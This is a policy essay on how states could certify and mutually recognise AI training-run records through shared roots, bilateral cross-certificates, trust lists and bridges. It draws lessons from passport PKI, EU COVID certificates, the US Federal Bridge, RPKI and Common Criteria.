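The risk is worst if a chip acts on signed instructions, as in Petrie's design for chips that need a licence to keep working. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie says an attacker might use a quantum computer to produce valid licences. Breaking one key would unlock every chip that relies on it. According to Ansari, the authority couldn't switch to a safer key because the public key and the ECDSA check are both built into the chip's circuits.

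### Can the root stop a chip from running?

A root that certifies evidence and a root that issues licences have very different powers, although both sign documents. If a data centre's certificate expires, its chips keep running. A regulator may refuse to accept its records, and a law may then forbid the operator from selling its models, but a government or court has to make that decision. An expired licence slows or stops the chip automatically. Ansari mentions a proposed scheme in which a GPU without a valid licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance.

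There are good arguments for the stronger power. Certificates reveal little about chips that an operator has hidden. Baker and colleagues say tamper-proof chips that blocked forbidden work would fill this gap, but would face major technical problems and involve serious trade-offs. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a government that claims to have lost chips but secretly uses them in breach of an agreement. The claim would be less worrying if everyone could see that the missing chips would get no more licences.

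Whoever can stop chips can also threaten another country's economy. Ansari thinks many states would find it unacceptable to concentrate this power in one authority. If several states shared it and each had a veto, any one of them could lock everyone's chips by refusing to renew the rules. Aarne and Petrie consider a worse case, in which that state has already found a way around the controls on its own chips and is the only one that can keep working.

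One suggestion is that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. In the terms used above, this is a 1-of-7 threshold, so the chip stops only if all seven states refuse. This prevents a rival alone from cutting operators off, but it also lets one friendly government rescue an operator that has broken the rules.

Aarne and Petrie think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than agreements that chips enforce automatically. A side that discovers cheating under a verification agreement can respond at once. Under an enforced agreement, it might first have to find a way to remove the restrictions from its own chips while the cheater built up a lead. They make an exception for cases where breaking the rules for even a few hours could cause a catastrophe, though they don't currently find such cases very plausible.

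A shared root that only certified evidence would therefore require less of its members, and they could build it without changing any chips. To limit the root to certifying evidence, they should leave its public key out of the chips, so that no chip accepts the root's signature as an instruction. If some members also wanted licences, they could set up a separate authority with different keys and key holders.

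Even then, a company could connect the two, for example by releasing its model's decryption key only to machines with a valid certificate from the shared root. The chips would still work, but a data centre that lost its certificate would lose access to the model. Members that wanted to limit the root's power would need to agree on what companies may do with its certificates.

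## Can bilateral recognition take the place of a shared root?

States could exchange training records without giving anyone a key above their own. Each would keep its national root and choose which foreign authorities to accept. Galexia's *PKI Interoperability Models* (2005), a consultancy's comparison of ways to connect certificate systems, treats recognition as a political and contractual process. Cross-certificates and bridges are technical ways to implement it.

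Between two states, bilateral recognition can fully replace a shared root for authenticating keys. With three or more, each state also has to decide whether to accept the states its partners recognize, and most of the difficulties come from that decision.

### Three ways to join national roots

Suppose a regulator in Country A receives a training-run record from an operator in Country B. To keep the chains short, assume each national authority certifies its operators directly. The regulator's trust anchor is the key of A's national authority.

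The simplest link is a cross-certificate, which A's authority signs for the key of B's authority. The regulator checks the certificate with A's key, reads B's key from it, and follows the chain from there down to the record. This lets A accept B's records, but for B to accept A's, B's authority must sign a cross-certificate for A's key.

A trust list shortens the chain. A's government signs a list of the foreign keys it accepts, and the regulator starts checking the chain from B's key on that list. Shimaoka, Hastings and Nielsen (2008) note in *Memorandum for Multi-Domain Public Key Infrastructure Interoperability* that people often create such lists without the listed authorities' knowledge. A could therefore recognise B without negotiating anything.

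The checking software accepts a chain that leads to any key on the list. Cooper, Dzambasow and colleagues (2005) warn in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure* that one stolen key or rogue entry may therefore compromise the whole system, although they consider a short, well-managed list efficient. A's list would also have to state what each foreign authority may certify, because a key alone does not include those limits.

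Several states could share one list, much as users of the C2PA standard do. But whoever signs the list decides whose certificates all of those states accept, which is nearly as much power as the operator of a shared root would have.

The third option is a bridge authority, which exchanges cross-certificates with every member. The regulator starts from A's key, checks A's cross-certificate for the bridge, then the bridge's cross-certificate for B, and continues as before. Shimaoka and colleagues say no member should use the bridge's own key as its trust anchor. They want the bridge to have a neutral operator, either an independent third party or a consortium of the members.

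A dishonest bridge could do almost as much damage as a dishonest shared root, for example by certifying a fake authority for Country B. *Managing Interoperability in Non-Hierarchical Public Key Infrastructures* (Hesse and Lemire, early 2000s) describes two defences that members control themselves. A's cross-certificate for the bridge can exclude all names in Country A, so that A's regulators reject any certificate that comes through the bridge and claims to belong to a domestic operator. It can also exclude a country that A doesn't trust. Neither defence would expose the fake authority for B, because A has agreed to accept B's names from the bridge.

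| Method | Path that A's regulator follows | Who can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-certificate | A's key → B's authority → operator | B's authority, and B's partners if A sets no limits |
| Trust list | B's key, from A's list → operator | Anyone who can change the list, and any authority on it |
| Bridge | A's key → bridge → B's authority → operator | The bridge and B's authority |

None of these methods provides the common chip and verifier authorities in the invented hierarchy, so each state would have to decide which chip makers' roots to accept. If B's authority also accredits verifiers, A may end up relying on a laboratory B chose to check B's own operators.

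### How many agreements would it take?

If each of *n* members recognises every other member, and they do it in pairs, then:

agreements = *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

cross-certificates = *n*(*n* − 1)

A bridge needs *n* agreements and 2*n* cross-certificates.

| Members | Agreements in pairs | Cross-certificates in pairs | Agreements with a bridge | Cross-certificates with a bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
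| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 45 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| 30 | 435 | 870 | 30 | 60 |

With three members the totals are the same, and a bridge would only add another organisation to run. With thirty, pairwise recognition takes more than 14 times as many agreements. A thirty-first member would have to negotiate 30 more, or just one with a bridge. (Cooper and colleagues call the growth in pairwise links exponential, but it is quadratic: doubling the membership roughly quadruples the number.)

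The main difficulty with bilateral recognition would be negotiating the agreements. The 40 national authorities in the invented hierarchy would need 780 of them to recognise one another in pairs, and each might require two governments to examine each other's methods of inspecting data centres. Signing the certificates would be easy. If they were renewed every two years, each authority would sign about 20 cross-certificates a year, almost the same as the shared root's 21. Trust lists avoid the negotiations, but a careful government would still want to assess each of the other 39 authorities before listing it.

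### Getting in through a partner's partner

Because recognition takes that much work, many states would probably recognise only a few others. Suppose A recognises B, B recognises C, and D recognises only A, each by signing a cross-certificate for the state it recognises. An operator in C then sends a training-run record to the regulator in A, which has no agreement with C.

If the cross-certificates contain no limits, the regulator's software can build this chain:

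A's key → B's authority → C's authority → operator in C → training-run record

Every signature is valid, so A accepts the record even though nobody in A has looked at how C inspects its data centres. D's regulators would accept it too, through A and B, although D has never dealt with B or C.

A can prevent this with a path-length limit, the same depth limit as in the invented hierarchy. According to Cooper, the limit counts only intermediate certificates, not the last one in the chain. If A sets the limit to zero in its cross-certificate for B, an operator in B still passes because its certificate is the last one. An operator in C fails because B's cross-certificate for C's authority is an extra intermediate certificate.

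| Regulator's country | Foreign records accepted without limits | Foreign records accepted if every limit is zero |
|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | B |
| B | C | C |
| C | None | None |
| D | A, B and C | A |

There are 12 ways for one of these countries to accept another's records. Without limits, 6 of them work, and with limits only 3 do. C's regulator accepts no foreign records in either case because C hasn't recognised anyone.

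The gaps matter even when C's operator is honest. Suppose the hypothetical base model came from C, and a company in B fine-tuned it and now wants to sell it in A. A's regulator can check the fine-tuning record, which covers about 1.4 × 10²² operations, but it can't accept the record of the base run, which took about 2.1 × 10²⁵. The evidence it accepts therefore covers less than 0.1% of the computation.

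A wants to limit which countries it recognises, but a path-length limit only restricts the number of certificates in a chain. If B has a separate run authority, as in the invented hierarchy, A must allow one more intermediate certificate for B's operators to pass. If C's national authority certifies its operators directly, C's chain then fits within the same limit. A limit on names would work better. A can restrict its cross-certificate to names in Country B, which excludes operators with names in C however C organises its authorities.

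D also needs its own limits. If A sets its limit to zero and D sets none, D's software will reject C but accept B through A. Shimaoka and colleagues advise authorities to put such limits in the cross-certificate itself, since they can't guarantee that every regulator will configure its software correctly. They also say a member should tell its partners whenever it joins another group, so the partners can replace their cross-certificates if necessary.

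Whatever the limits on certificates, B could examine C's training run and sign its own report about it. A's software would treat this like any other valid report from B. A and B would have to specify in their agreement whether B may do this.

Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* describes a similar case on the web. The US government applied to have its certificate system, the Federal PKI, included among the authorities that Mozilla's software trusts. The application seemed unlikely ever to succeed, because bringing the whole system into line with Mozilla's policies would have been hard. But from 2009 Symantec, which Mozilla already trusted, regularly had a valid cross-certificate for the federal system's bridge. As far as Mozilla could tell, this made every certificate in the Federal PKI publicly trusted.

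Symantec seems not to have understood this effect on browsers until about February 2016. It let the cross-certificate expire that July instead of revoking it. Symantec blamed browsers for failing to process the policy labels that the Federal PKI used to control trust. The episode suggests that states should test the software that will check their certificates before they rely on limits written in those certificates.

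The right path can also be hard for software to find. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which only six authorities and 22 cross-certificates create 5,092,429 possible paths between one of the authorities and one certificate holder. They recommend rejecting paths in which the same name and key appear twice, which removes most of the pointless ones.

### When is one country's "high" equal to another's?

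States that recognise each other may still inspect data centres to different standards. An authority can use a separate policy label for each level of assurance, and *policy mapping* specifies which foreign labels software should treat as equivalent.

A's authority might declare in its cross-certificate for B that "B Level 3" is equivalent to "A High". A regulator that requires "A High" will then accept a Level 3 record from B. According to Hesse and Lemire, regulators' software therefore only has to recognize their own country's labels. The declaration doesn't bind B, which may decide that "A High" is equivalent only to its own Level 2.

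With a bridge, this takes two mappings. A's authority matches "Bridge High" to "A High", and the bridge matches "B Level 3" to "Bridge High". The bridge has to assess B's rules, but A might never compare them directly with its own.

Small differences can build up over several mappings. Suppose A's top level requires an operator to account for 99% of a site's chip-hours, B's requires 97%, and C's requires 95%. A decides that B's level is close enough to its own, and B decides the same about C's. If A's software accepts both mappings, it treats C's 95% as equal to A's 99%.

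Of the 14.4 million chip-hours in the invented run, the operator could leave this much unexplained:

| Level | Chip-hours unexplained | Operations possible in that time |
|---|---|---|
| A, 99% | 144,000 | 2.1 × 10²³ |
| B, 97% | 432,000 | 6.2 × 10²³ |
| C, 95% | 720,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |

The last figure is slightly above the level at which the draft treaty described earlier would ban a training run. Neither mapping looks unreasonable alone, but together they could hide a banned run.

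A can prevent this by forbidding further mappings. According to Cooper, an authority can specify how many more certificates may appear in the chain before mapping must stop. If A sets this limit to zero in its cross-certificate for B, its software will apply A's mapping but ignore B's mapping for C. For a bridge, Hesse and Lemire recommend a limit of one in the member's cross-certificate, which lets the bridge map its own labels to other members' labels but prevents anyone further along the chain from adding another mapping.

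A chain can also lose labels. The IETF's *Updates to X.509 Policy Validation* (Benjamin, 2024) explains that a chain keeps only the policies found in every certificate, after any mappings. Suppose A, B and C all have labels for verified computation and verified training data, but B has mapped only C's computation label. A could then accept C's evidence about computation, but A's software would not recognize C's label for verified training data.

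### A training run in two states

Some developers train one model across several data centres, and the sites may be in states that don't recognise each other, such as B and D in the earlier example. Suppose a developer uses 4,000 chips in each country for 60 days, at the same speed as in the invented run. Each site performs about 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations, for a total of about 1.7 × 10²⁵.

If B and D both had a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, like the EU's, the run would exceed it. But each regulator can verify only the half in its own country, which is below the threshold. A recognises B but not D, so it also counts only 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. All three regulators could miss the model without anyone forging a signature.

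B's regulator might still notice that something is missing, because the sites have to exchange weight updates during training. If a verifier repeats a segment of the work in B without the updates from D, it won't get the recorded result. This would reveal that another site had taken part, but not how much computation it had done. B could then presume that the run was above the threshold until somebody verified the rest.

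A regulator could also count the same run twice. If each site files a record for the whole run, a regulator that adds the two together will get 3.3 × 10²⁵, twice the real total. Both records describe the same final weights, so a matching hash should expose the overlap, but only if B and D calculate the hash in the same way. If B requires a hash of every file and D requires one hash of a combined archive, the records may look like two different models.

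To avoid both mistakes, the records would need a common run number, and each site would report only the work of its own chips:

total computation = operations in B + operations in D

Someone still has to verify both parts. A third state that recognised B and D could verify them and sign the total, but B and D could use its result only if they also recognised that state.

The problem gets worse as developers use more sites. Suppose a regulator recognises 20 of the 29 other members of a group. If a developer picked three of those 29 countries at random, the regulator could verify the whole run only about 31% of the time. A developer with something to hide would deliberately include a country the regulator doesn't recognise.

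### Do the advantages of pairs survive?

Two states could start with one agreement and two cross-certificates, without creating a new organisation or deciding who holds shares of a root key. Cross-signing can work quickly. Let's Encrypt, now a major issuer of website certificates, started with a cross-certificate from IdenTrust, an established authority, while it waited for software makers to accept its own root (Hiller, Amann and Hohlfeld, 2020, *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing*).

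Each state would also keep its veto. Under a 5-of-7 shared root, five key holders could admit an authority that the other two opposed, whereas A can refuse to recognise anyone. This is an advantage, but the strength of A's veto depends on the limits in its cross-certificates.

Revoking the cross-certificate it issued to B may not be enough to end A's recognition of B. If A also recognises Country E without limits, and E recognises B, A will still accept B's records through E. Hiller and colleagues studied 225 million web certificates and found that cross-signing can leave valid paths open after a revocation. They also say that software other than browsers often ignores revocations. A would therefore need to find every route to B and use software that checks for revoked certificates.

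Critics could say that networks of pairs are only as strong as their weakest member. If 30 authorities each had an independent 1% chance per year of certifying a false record, the chance that at least one did so would be:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

This is a good argument against unlimited transitive trust, but it doesn't favour a shared root. Members of a shared root would also accept certificates from all the other members, so they would face the same 26% risk. A common admission process might make each authority more reliable. Bilateral agreements with strict limits would expose each state to fewer authorities but leave more gaps.

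Those gaps are a stronger objection to bilateral recognition. Covering every pair among 30 members would take 435 agreements, and the last to be signed would probably be between rivals, which may have the most reason to want evidence about each other.

The lack of a common record is easier to fix. Hiller and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks cross-signing on the web, but the US government's *FPKI Ecosystem Changes* includes a graph of how the authorities in the Federal PKI certify one another, with a data file from a weekly update. States could publish a similar register of cross-certificates, and another of training runs, without creating a shared root. However, every state that hosted large training runs would have to contribute to the register of runs to prevent omissions and double counting.

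### Which uses need everyone?

Bilateral recognition works best when a developer needs a certificate, for example to sell a model. If the regulator won't accept the developer's record, the developer has a reason to train in a recognised country or ask its own government to negotiate an agreement.

Bilateral recognition works badly when the threat is an unrecorded training run. Under a worldwide limit on training, a state whose certificates other states don't recognise could be hosting a forbidden run, and refusing those certificates wouldn't stop it.

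| Use | Recognition needed | Are pairs enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a compute threshold to a foreign model | The regulator's state recognises every state that hosted part of the run | Yes for one site; often not for a split run |
| Checking conditions on exported chips | The exporting state recognises the importing state | Yes, until someone moves the chips to a third country |
| Tracing a fine-tuned or merged model | The regulator's state recognises every state in the model's history | Only if none is missing |
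| A training limit between two rivals | The rivals recognise each other | Yes for sites at home; sites abroad involve other states |
| A worldwide limit on training | Every state with enough chips takes part, under common rules for counting | No |

A shared root would make it easier to combine records for the worldwide limit, but it couldn't supply records from states that refused to join.

States could begin with bilateral recognition and later add a more central arrangement, such as a bridge. Because each regulator starts verification from its own national key, states could join a bridge without replacing their operators' certificates. Shimaoka and colleagues advise members of a bridge not to keep direct cross-certificates with one another, so the first partners would eventually retire the ones they had issued to each other.

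They also describe a "unifying" authority, which certifies existing national roots from above. A regulator that wants to check foreign records can adopt the new authority's key as its trust anchor, while one that handles only domestic records can keep using its national key. States could so add a shared root after gaining some experience of accepting one another's evidence.

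## What have existing cross-border certificate systems shown?

Governments already rely on foreign keys to check passports, health records, contracts and security products. Most of these systems have no shared root above their members. So far, states seem willing to exchange keys with almost anyone, including rivals, but much more reluctant to accept a foreign judgement on matters affecting their own security.

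### Passports: national roots and a common directory

Electronic passports are the largest example. Each one has a chip that holds the owner's details and a signature from the issuing state. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, sets the standard.

Each issuing state runs one root for its passports. The root certifies the keys that sign individual passports, and states normally replace those keys after three months or 100,000 documents. At the border, a computer checks the signature on the passport's chip against the signing key's certificate, and that certificate against the issuing state's root. Hornek (2026), in *ICAO Doc 9303 & Post Quantum Cryptography (PQC)*, calls this a sovereign trust framework with "no single root". The private root key has to stay with the issuing state.

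The receiving state needs an authentic copy of each foreign root certificate. ICAO's *Validating CSCA Certificates* explains that trust in the certificate must come from outside the certificate system, but the standard doesn't prescribe how to establish that trust. The issuing state can have a diplomat hand over the certificate, or it can email the certificate if the recipient checks it against something sent separately, such as a printed hash in the diplomatic mail. A cautious government can first read the issuer's certificate policy, which, according to ICAO's *What is a Certificate Policy?*, describes how the issuer runs its system.

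By November 2025, 165 states had issued electronic travel documents, according to ICAO. Sharing root certificates in pairs would take them 13,530 exchanges, and a state would have to repeat its exchanges whenever it replaced its root key. ICAO opened a public key directory in 2007 to reduce the need for such exchanges.

A participant deposits its root certificate with ICAO at a ceremony. ICAO uses it to check the signing certificates and revocation lists that the participant uploads, then publishes them for download. To share roots, a state compiles the foreign roots it has verified into a *master list* and signs it. Other states can use that list instead of contacting every issuer. ICAO advises that a state can be more confident in a root it has obtained from several sources.

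ICAO also compiles its own master list, which the United Nations signs. At the end of 2025 it contained 536 certificates from 95 issuers, according to ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026). That is an average of between five and six per issuer, probably because a root key signs for only three to five years while many passports last for ten. An AI scheme would also need to keep old certificates, because a model may stay in use longer than the key that signed its training record.

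ICAO's master list is a trust list, not a shared root. Nobody has to use it, and a state can compare it with lists from other governments. But a small state that downloads only ICAO's list relies on it almost as heavily as it would on a shared root.

### Who joined, and who checks?

The directory grew slowly. According to ICAO (2026), it had six founding participants in March 2007 and reached 50 participants in April 2016, 100 in November 2024, 107 at the end of 2025 and 110 by June 2026. Six of the 107 are not sovereign states (the UN, the EU, a southern African regional body, Hong Kong, Macao and Bermuda), so at least 64 of the 165 issuing states were then outside the directory.

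The annual fee for 2026 is about $18,400, so cost probably isn't the main obstacle. A lack of expertise may matter more, since ICAO (2026) says newer participants tend to have little experience of issuing or checking electronic documents. Integration can also take years after joining. Biometric Update reports that Nigeria joined in 2009 but completed its integration only in 2026.

A country's passports can be checked even if it hasn't joined the directory. The US border agency can verify passports from every country in its visa-waiver programme except Andorra, according to *Wyden Applauds CBP for Upgrading Borders Security*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. Two of those countries, Denmark and Portugal, hadn't joined the directory when the agency built its system, so the agency must have obtained their roots directly or from a master list.

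The US, China, Russia, Ukraine and Iran all take part in the electronic passport system, despite the hostility between some of them. This is encouraging for AI certification because it shows that rivals can exchange keys and agree on a file format. It doesn't show that they would believe each other's claims about subjects as sensitive as weapons, since accepting a genuine passport doesn't require that.

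Many states have been slow to use the keys they exchanged. The US, which already required visitors from visa-waiver countries to carry electronic passports, joined the directory in November 2007. Its auditors found in 2010 that the border authorities had no software to verify the passports' signatures, and the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2018) complained that they still had none. The border agency introduced the check in June 2022. After checking more than 3 million passports, it said the system had contributed to 12 arrests.

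So for over 14 years, a well-funded country that had been a member since the founding year could have failed to notice a false signature on a passport. A training-run record would have the same weakness if the foreign regulator filed it without checking its signature. Members of an AI scheme might have to report how many records they check as well as how many they issue.

Other states check documents against old data. In ICAO's *Propuesta de oportunidades de mejora en la implementación* (2025), Argentina and 16 other Latin American and Caribbean states warned that some countries don't regularly download new certificates and revocation lists. They asked for training, regional cooperation and a central online service to answer queries in real time. In its later summary of the requests that its assembly passed on for study, ICAO mentions only the training and regional cooperation.

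The directory also contains certificates that don't fully follow the standard. ICAO kept them in a separate section until 2021. It says it stopped because the directory isn't a regulator and shouldn't decide whether a certificate conforms. States have to deal with these certificates themselves, because refusing them would strand travellers with genuine passports.

A country code doesn't always identify a single passport issuer. Mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao each issue passports under their own root, but all three use the code CN, so a border computer must also read the organisation's name to tell them apart. The hypothetical AI hierarchy limits each national authority to names in its own country, so its members would have to settle cases like this before writing the limits.

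The lack of a common root also means that each passport issuer has to change its own root to move to quantum-resistant signatures. With a single root, one organisation could set a date for changing the top key. Border systems will have to accept old and new passports for years. Hornek lists three possible outcomes: separate old and new systems, linked systems with hybrid certificates, or a new system only. ICAO plans to ask states which steps they prefer.

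### The COVID certificate: the same design, built in months

The EU Digital COVID Certificate was a signed record of a vaccination, test or recovery, usually shown as a QR code. Each country kept its own signing keys and sent the matching public keys to a gateway run by the European Commission. Every other country downloaded these public keys, so a checking app could verify a certificate without contacting the country that issued it. The traveller's medical data didn't pass through the gateway.

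The EU Digital COVID Certificate system resembles the passport directory but grew much faster. The EU adopted the regulation for it in June 2021, and 43 countries had connected by October, according to the European Commission (2021). The Commission reported that 76 countries and territories had connected by the end of 2022, made up of the 27 member states and 49 others.

| Participants | Time for the passport directory | Time for the COVID certificate |
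|---|---|---|
| 43 | 7 years | About 4 months |
| 76 | Nearly 14 years | Less than 19 months |

EU law required the 27 member states to take part. The other participants had a strong and immediate reason to join, because their citizens wanted to travel and their hotels wanted visitors. They could also copy working software. An AI scheme might grow as fast if a certificate opened a large market, but a treaty that only restricted its members would give countries less reason to join.

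Countries outside the EU joined through *equivalence decisions*, which the Commission adopted after EU officials had tested a country's certificates. Under these decisions, the EU accepted the certificates on the same terms as its own. The first few countries included North Macedonia, Turkey and Ukraine in August 2021, and Agence Europe reports that they agreed to recognise EU certificates in return. According to EU Neighbours South's *Tunisia* (2021), a later batch included Taiwan, which no EU member recognises as a state. The decisions referred to "countries and territories", so the Commission could accept Taiwan's health certificates without taking a position on its status. A scheme for AI chips would need similar wording because so many of the chips come from Taiwan.

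An equivalence decision combined two judgements. In Tunisia's case, for example, the EU accepted that a key belonged to the Tunisian health authorities and that a Tunisian certificate meant the same as a European one. Judging equivalence was fairly easy for a vaccination record with a few standard fields. It would be much harder for a training-run record, because equivalence depends on how well each country inspects its data centres.

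The EU's COVID certificate gateway could not verify that a certificate's contents were true. In October 2021, certificates in the name of Adolf Hitler circulated online and passed official checking apps. The European Commission said nobody had stolen the signing keys, and someone had probably misused access to a system that issued real certificates. Doctors and pharmacists in several countries also sold certificates to people they hadn't vaccinated, and signature checks could not detect this fraud because the signatures were valid.

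Revoking certificates across borders took longer to organise. A Commission report reproduced by EU Monitor covers a mechanism for exchanging lists of revoked certificates in its account of the gateway's technical development.

The EU regulation expired on 30 June 2023, and the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the technology for its Global Digital Health Certification Network the next day. The handover was possible because the members' keys had never depended on a Commission root. WHO could distribute the same kind of key list, and each country could still decide which documents to accept. ICAO had also set up its own list of health keys during the pandemic. It no longer adds certificates to that list but still maintains it and has built it into its new directory system. AI regulators could likewise start with a temporary gateway run by one bloc, then move it to a body with wider membership.

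### Comparing rules before accepting certificates

Passport and COVID certificates have nearly the same meaning everywhere. The US Federal Bridge had to handle certificates that organisations had issued under different rules, so it is a better test of the policy mapping described in the last section.

The bridge began in the early 2000s as a link between a handful of US federal agencies, which had each built their own certificate system. It now connects roughly a dozen systems directly. Some of these are bridges themselves, such as CertiPath, which serves aerospace and defence companies, so it indirectly reaches many more organisations.

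An applicant submits its certificate policy, and reviewers compare it with the bridge's own policy requirement by requirement, including how the applicant checks people's identities, where it keeps its keys, and how quickly it revokes a certificate. Independent auditors confirm that the applicant follows its policy, and engineers test whether the two systems work together. The federal agencies that govern the bridge then decide whether to admit the applicant and at which assurance level. If they admit it, the two sides sign an agreement and then exchange cross-certificates. Regular audits continue afterwards.

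This is slow, but it has worked for over two decades. Browsers accidentally trusted the federal system through Symantec, but not because of a mistake in comparing policies.

The US government is by far the most important user of the Federal Bridge and also writes its rules, an advantage that an international AI bridge would lack. A defence contractor that wants the Pentagon to accept its employees' certificates adjusts its policy to fit those rules. Neither China nor the US would agree to adjust its policy to fit the other's rules, so the countries joining an AI bridge would first have to agree on a common policy that none of them had the power to impose.

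The EU's trusted lists for electronic signatures have had a common policy from the start because EU law sets one. Each country supervises its own signature providers and publishes a signed list of those it has approved. The Commission signs a list of these lists, which software uses to find each national list and check that the right key signed it. The system covers the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A "qualified" signature from a provider in any of these countries has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature in all the others.

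Almost no country outside the EU has joined the system. Under the 2014 regulation, the EU could recognise another country's qualified signatures only through an international agreement, which required foreign providers to meet EU requirements and the other country to accept EU signatures in return. A 2024 amendment added a simpler option, allowing the Commission to recognise them by its own decision. Ukraine was the first outside country to have its list of providers added to a separate Commission list for foreign signatures, but this covered advanced signatures, a grade below qualified. EU software can therefore verify a Ukrainian signature, but the signature isn't automatically treated as equivalent to a handwritten one.

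After the UK left the EU, recognition of qualified signatures between them became one-sided. The UK's laws and supervised providers were almost identical to the EU's when it left, and it continued to accept EU qualified signatures. The EU stopped recognising British ones as qualified because the UK was no longer inside the legal system that guaranteed them. Similar technical standards were evidently not enough for mutual recognition, so a country could copy another's AI inspection rules word for word and still have its records refused.

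The passport directory and the EU lists both distribute national keys, but they differ mainly in the legal effect of a valid signature. A border officer who has verified a passport can still refuse entry, so a state gives up very little control by accepting the key. An EU court must give effect to a qualified signature, so the EU gives up some control whenever it recognises another country's providers. If a foreign training-run certificate automatically allowed a model to be sold, governments would probably be as selective as the EU. They might accept many more certificates if these only counted as evidence.

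### One root recommended, five built

Networks on the internet announce to one another which addresses they can reach. A network can announce addresses that belong to someone else, by mistake or on purpose, and so attract traffic meant for those addresses. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) reduces this risk by letting the holder of a block of addresses sign a statement naming the network that may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that don't match.

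The certificates follow the same hierarchy as the distribution of internet addresses. A central registry operated by ICANN allocates large blocks of addresses to five regional registries, one each for Africa, the Asia-Pacific, Europe and the Middle East, Latin America, and North America. The regional registries pass smaller blocks on to internet providers and other organisations. In 2010 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the design of internet standards, recommended a single root at the top of this hierarchy. If two registries then issued conflicting certificates for the same addresses, the root's certificates would reveal the conflict.

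The regional registries started without one. Most of them opened their services in 2011, each with its own root, and software that checks routes has to hold all five keys. There were several reasons for this:

- **Timing.** Each registry already had a list of its own members and could begin certifying them at once. A common root would have needed an agreement with ICANN on procedures, liability and equipment.
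- **Control.** ICANN ran the central registry under a US government contract until 2016. A root there would have given an organisation under one country's law some power over whether networks elsewhere were reachable.
- **Fragility.** Under the original rules, a certificate became invalid if it listed even one address that the certificate above it didn't cover. When addresses moved between regions, a small delay in updating the records could have invalidated the certificates of many unrelated networks.

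The registries solved the last problem by writing their root certificates to cover every address on the internet. This makes transfers safer, but it also lets any of the five registries certify any address. The system has lost much of the protection that narrower certificates would give, and it depends on each registry staying within its own region. An AI scheme with several regional roots should avoid this, for instance by limiting each root to the data centres in its region and agreeing in advance how to handle chips that move.

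Having five roots has also limited the damage from legal disputes. In 2011, Dutch police ordered the Amsterdam-based European registry to freeze the registration of four blocks of addresses connected to a criminal investigation. The registry complied and later challenged the order in court. In 2021, a court in Mauritius froze the African registry's bank accounts during a dispute with one of its members, and the registry then spent years without a functioning board. Neither case stopped the other registries from issuing certificates. If a single AI root were based in Amsterdam or Mauritius, every member would be exposed to the local courts.

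Networks could join one at a time, and signed statements did not cover more than half of the routes on IPv4, the older and still larger part of the internet, until 2024. That took thirteen years, which is slow for a system that almost everyone considers useful. The DNS root, by contrast, has a single key, but its hierarchy already had one undisputed top when ICANN introduced the signatures.

### Common Criteria: accepting a foreign laboratory's judgement

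The Common Criteria arrangement is the closest of these systems to what AI certification would require. It covers the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and the security modules in computers. A laboratory tests the product against an international standard, and a national agency checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The other member countries accept the certificate without repeating the tests.

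Agencies from five countries (Canada, France, Germany, the UK and the US) signed the first version in 1998, and membership has since grown to about 30. Members include India and Pakistan but not China or Russia. More than half of the members issue certificates, while the rest only accept them. Before a new country can issue certificates, experts from existing members observe one of its evaluations. They return periodically to check that it still meets the required standards.

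The standard has seven assurance levels. At first, members accepted each other's certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to level 2, because higher-level results were expensive and hard to compare between countries. They still accept some higher-level certificates if the evaluation follows detailed requirements that members wrote together for that type of product.

Level 2 requires only a modest evaluation. The laboratory tests the product, studies an outline of its design and looks for weaknesses that an attacker with basic skills and equipment could exploit. It doesn't have to read the source code below level 4. A verifier of AI training would want a stricter evaluation, because somebody has to read the training software's code and the attacker may be a government.

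The arrangement also lets a member refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with national law, with specific mention of products that protect classified information. So members accept foreign judgements on ordinary commercial security but can insist on their own tests when an error could harm national security. Many of the proposed uses for AI certificates fall into the second category.

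A smaller group of European countries went further, accepting each other's certificates up to level 4 for most products and up to level 7 for smart cards and similar devices. To do this, they supervised laboratories more closely and agreed on detailed attack methods for each type of device. An EU scheme has since taken over this work. Deeper recognition is therefore possible, but it has developed among a few allies and for hardware that experts have attacked and improved for decades, and AI chips don't yet have a comparable record.

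States could use the Common Criteria directly to certify the root of trust in an AI chip, which is much like the security modules that laboratories already evaluate. Common Criteria members could write a joint set of requirements for it. The certificate would give a foreign regulator evidence that the chip's key was hard to extract, but it wouldn't cover any particular training run.

### Does the certifier have a reason to lie?

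A state decides who its citizens are, so it is usually the best available source for the facts in the passports it signs. It also has good reason to be truthful, because its citizens would face longer queues and more visa requirements if other countries stopped trusting its passports.

In exceptional cases, a state may issue a genuine passport under a false name to hide someone's identity. British police said that the two Russian suspects in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning had travelled on genuine Russian passports, probably under false names. Investigators later identified them as military intelligence officers. Both passports would have passed a perfect signature check at Gatwick, where the suspects landed, because the Russian state had issued them.

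The passport system can tolerate some false identities. If one in a million of the billion electronic passports in circulation had a false identity, there would be 1,000 such passports, and border officers have other ways to catch some of the holders. Large training runs are far less common. If states reported 100 in a year and one record was false, that record might well be for the one run that broke the agreement.

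A state that attests its own restricted training run also controls more of the evidence. It may own the data centre, employ the inspectors, run the national authority and benefit from the finished model. Other countries cannot easily notice a false record, whereas a traveller using a false name may meet someone who knows him. The state could also gain a lasting military advantage by cheating.

The Common Criteria members face a milder version of this conflict. The National Security Agency runs the US certification scheme and also collects foreign intelligence. Such an agency might prefer to exploit a weakness it finds in a product rather than report it. Other members know this, which may be one reason they kept the right to do their own tests for sensitive systems.

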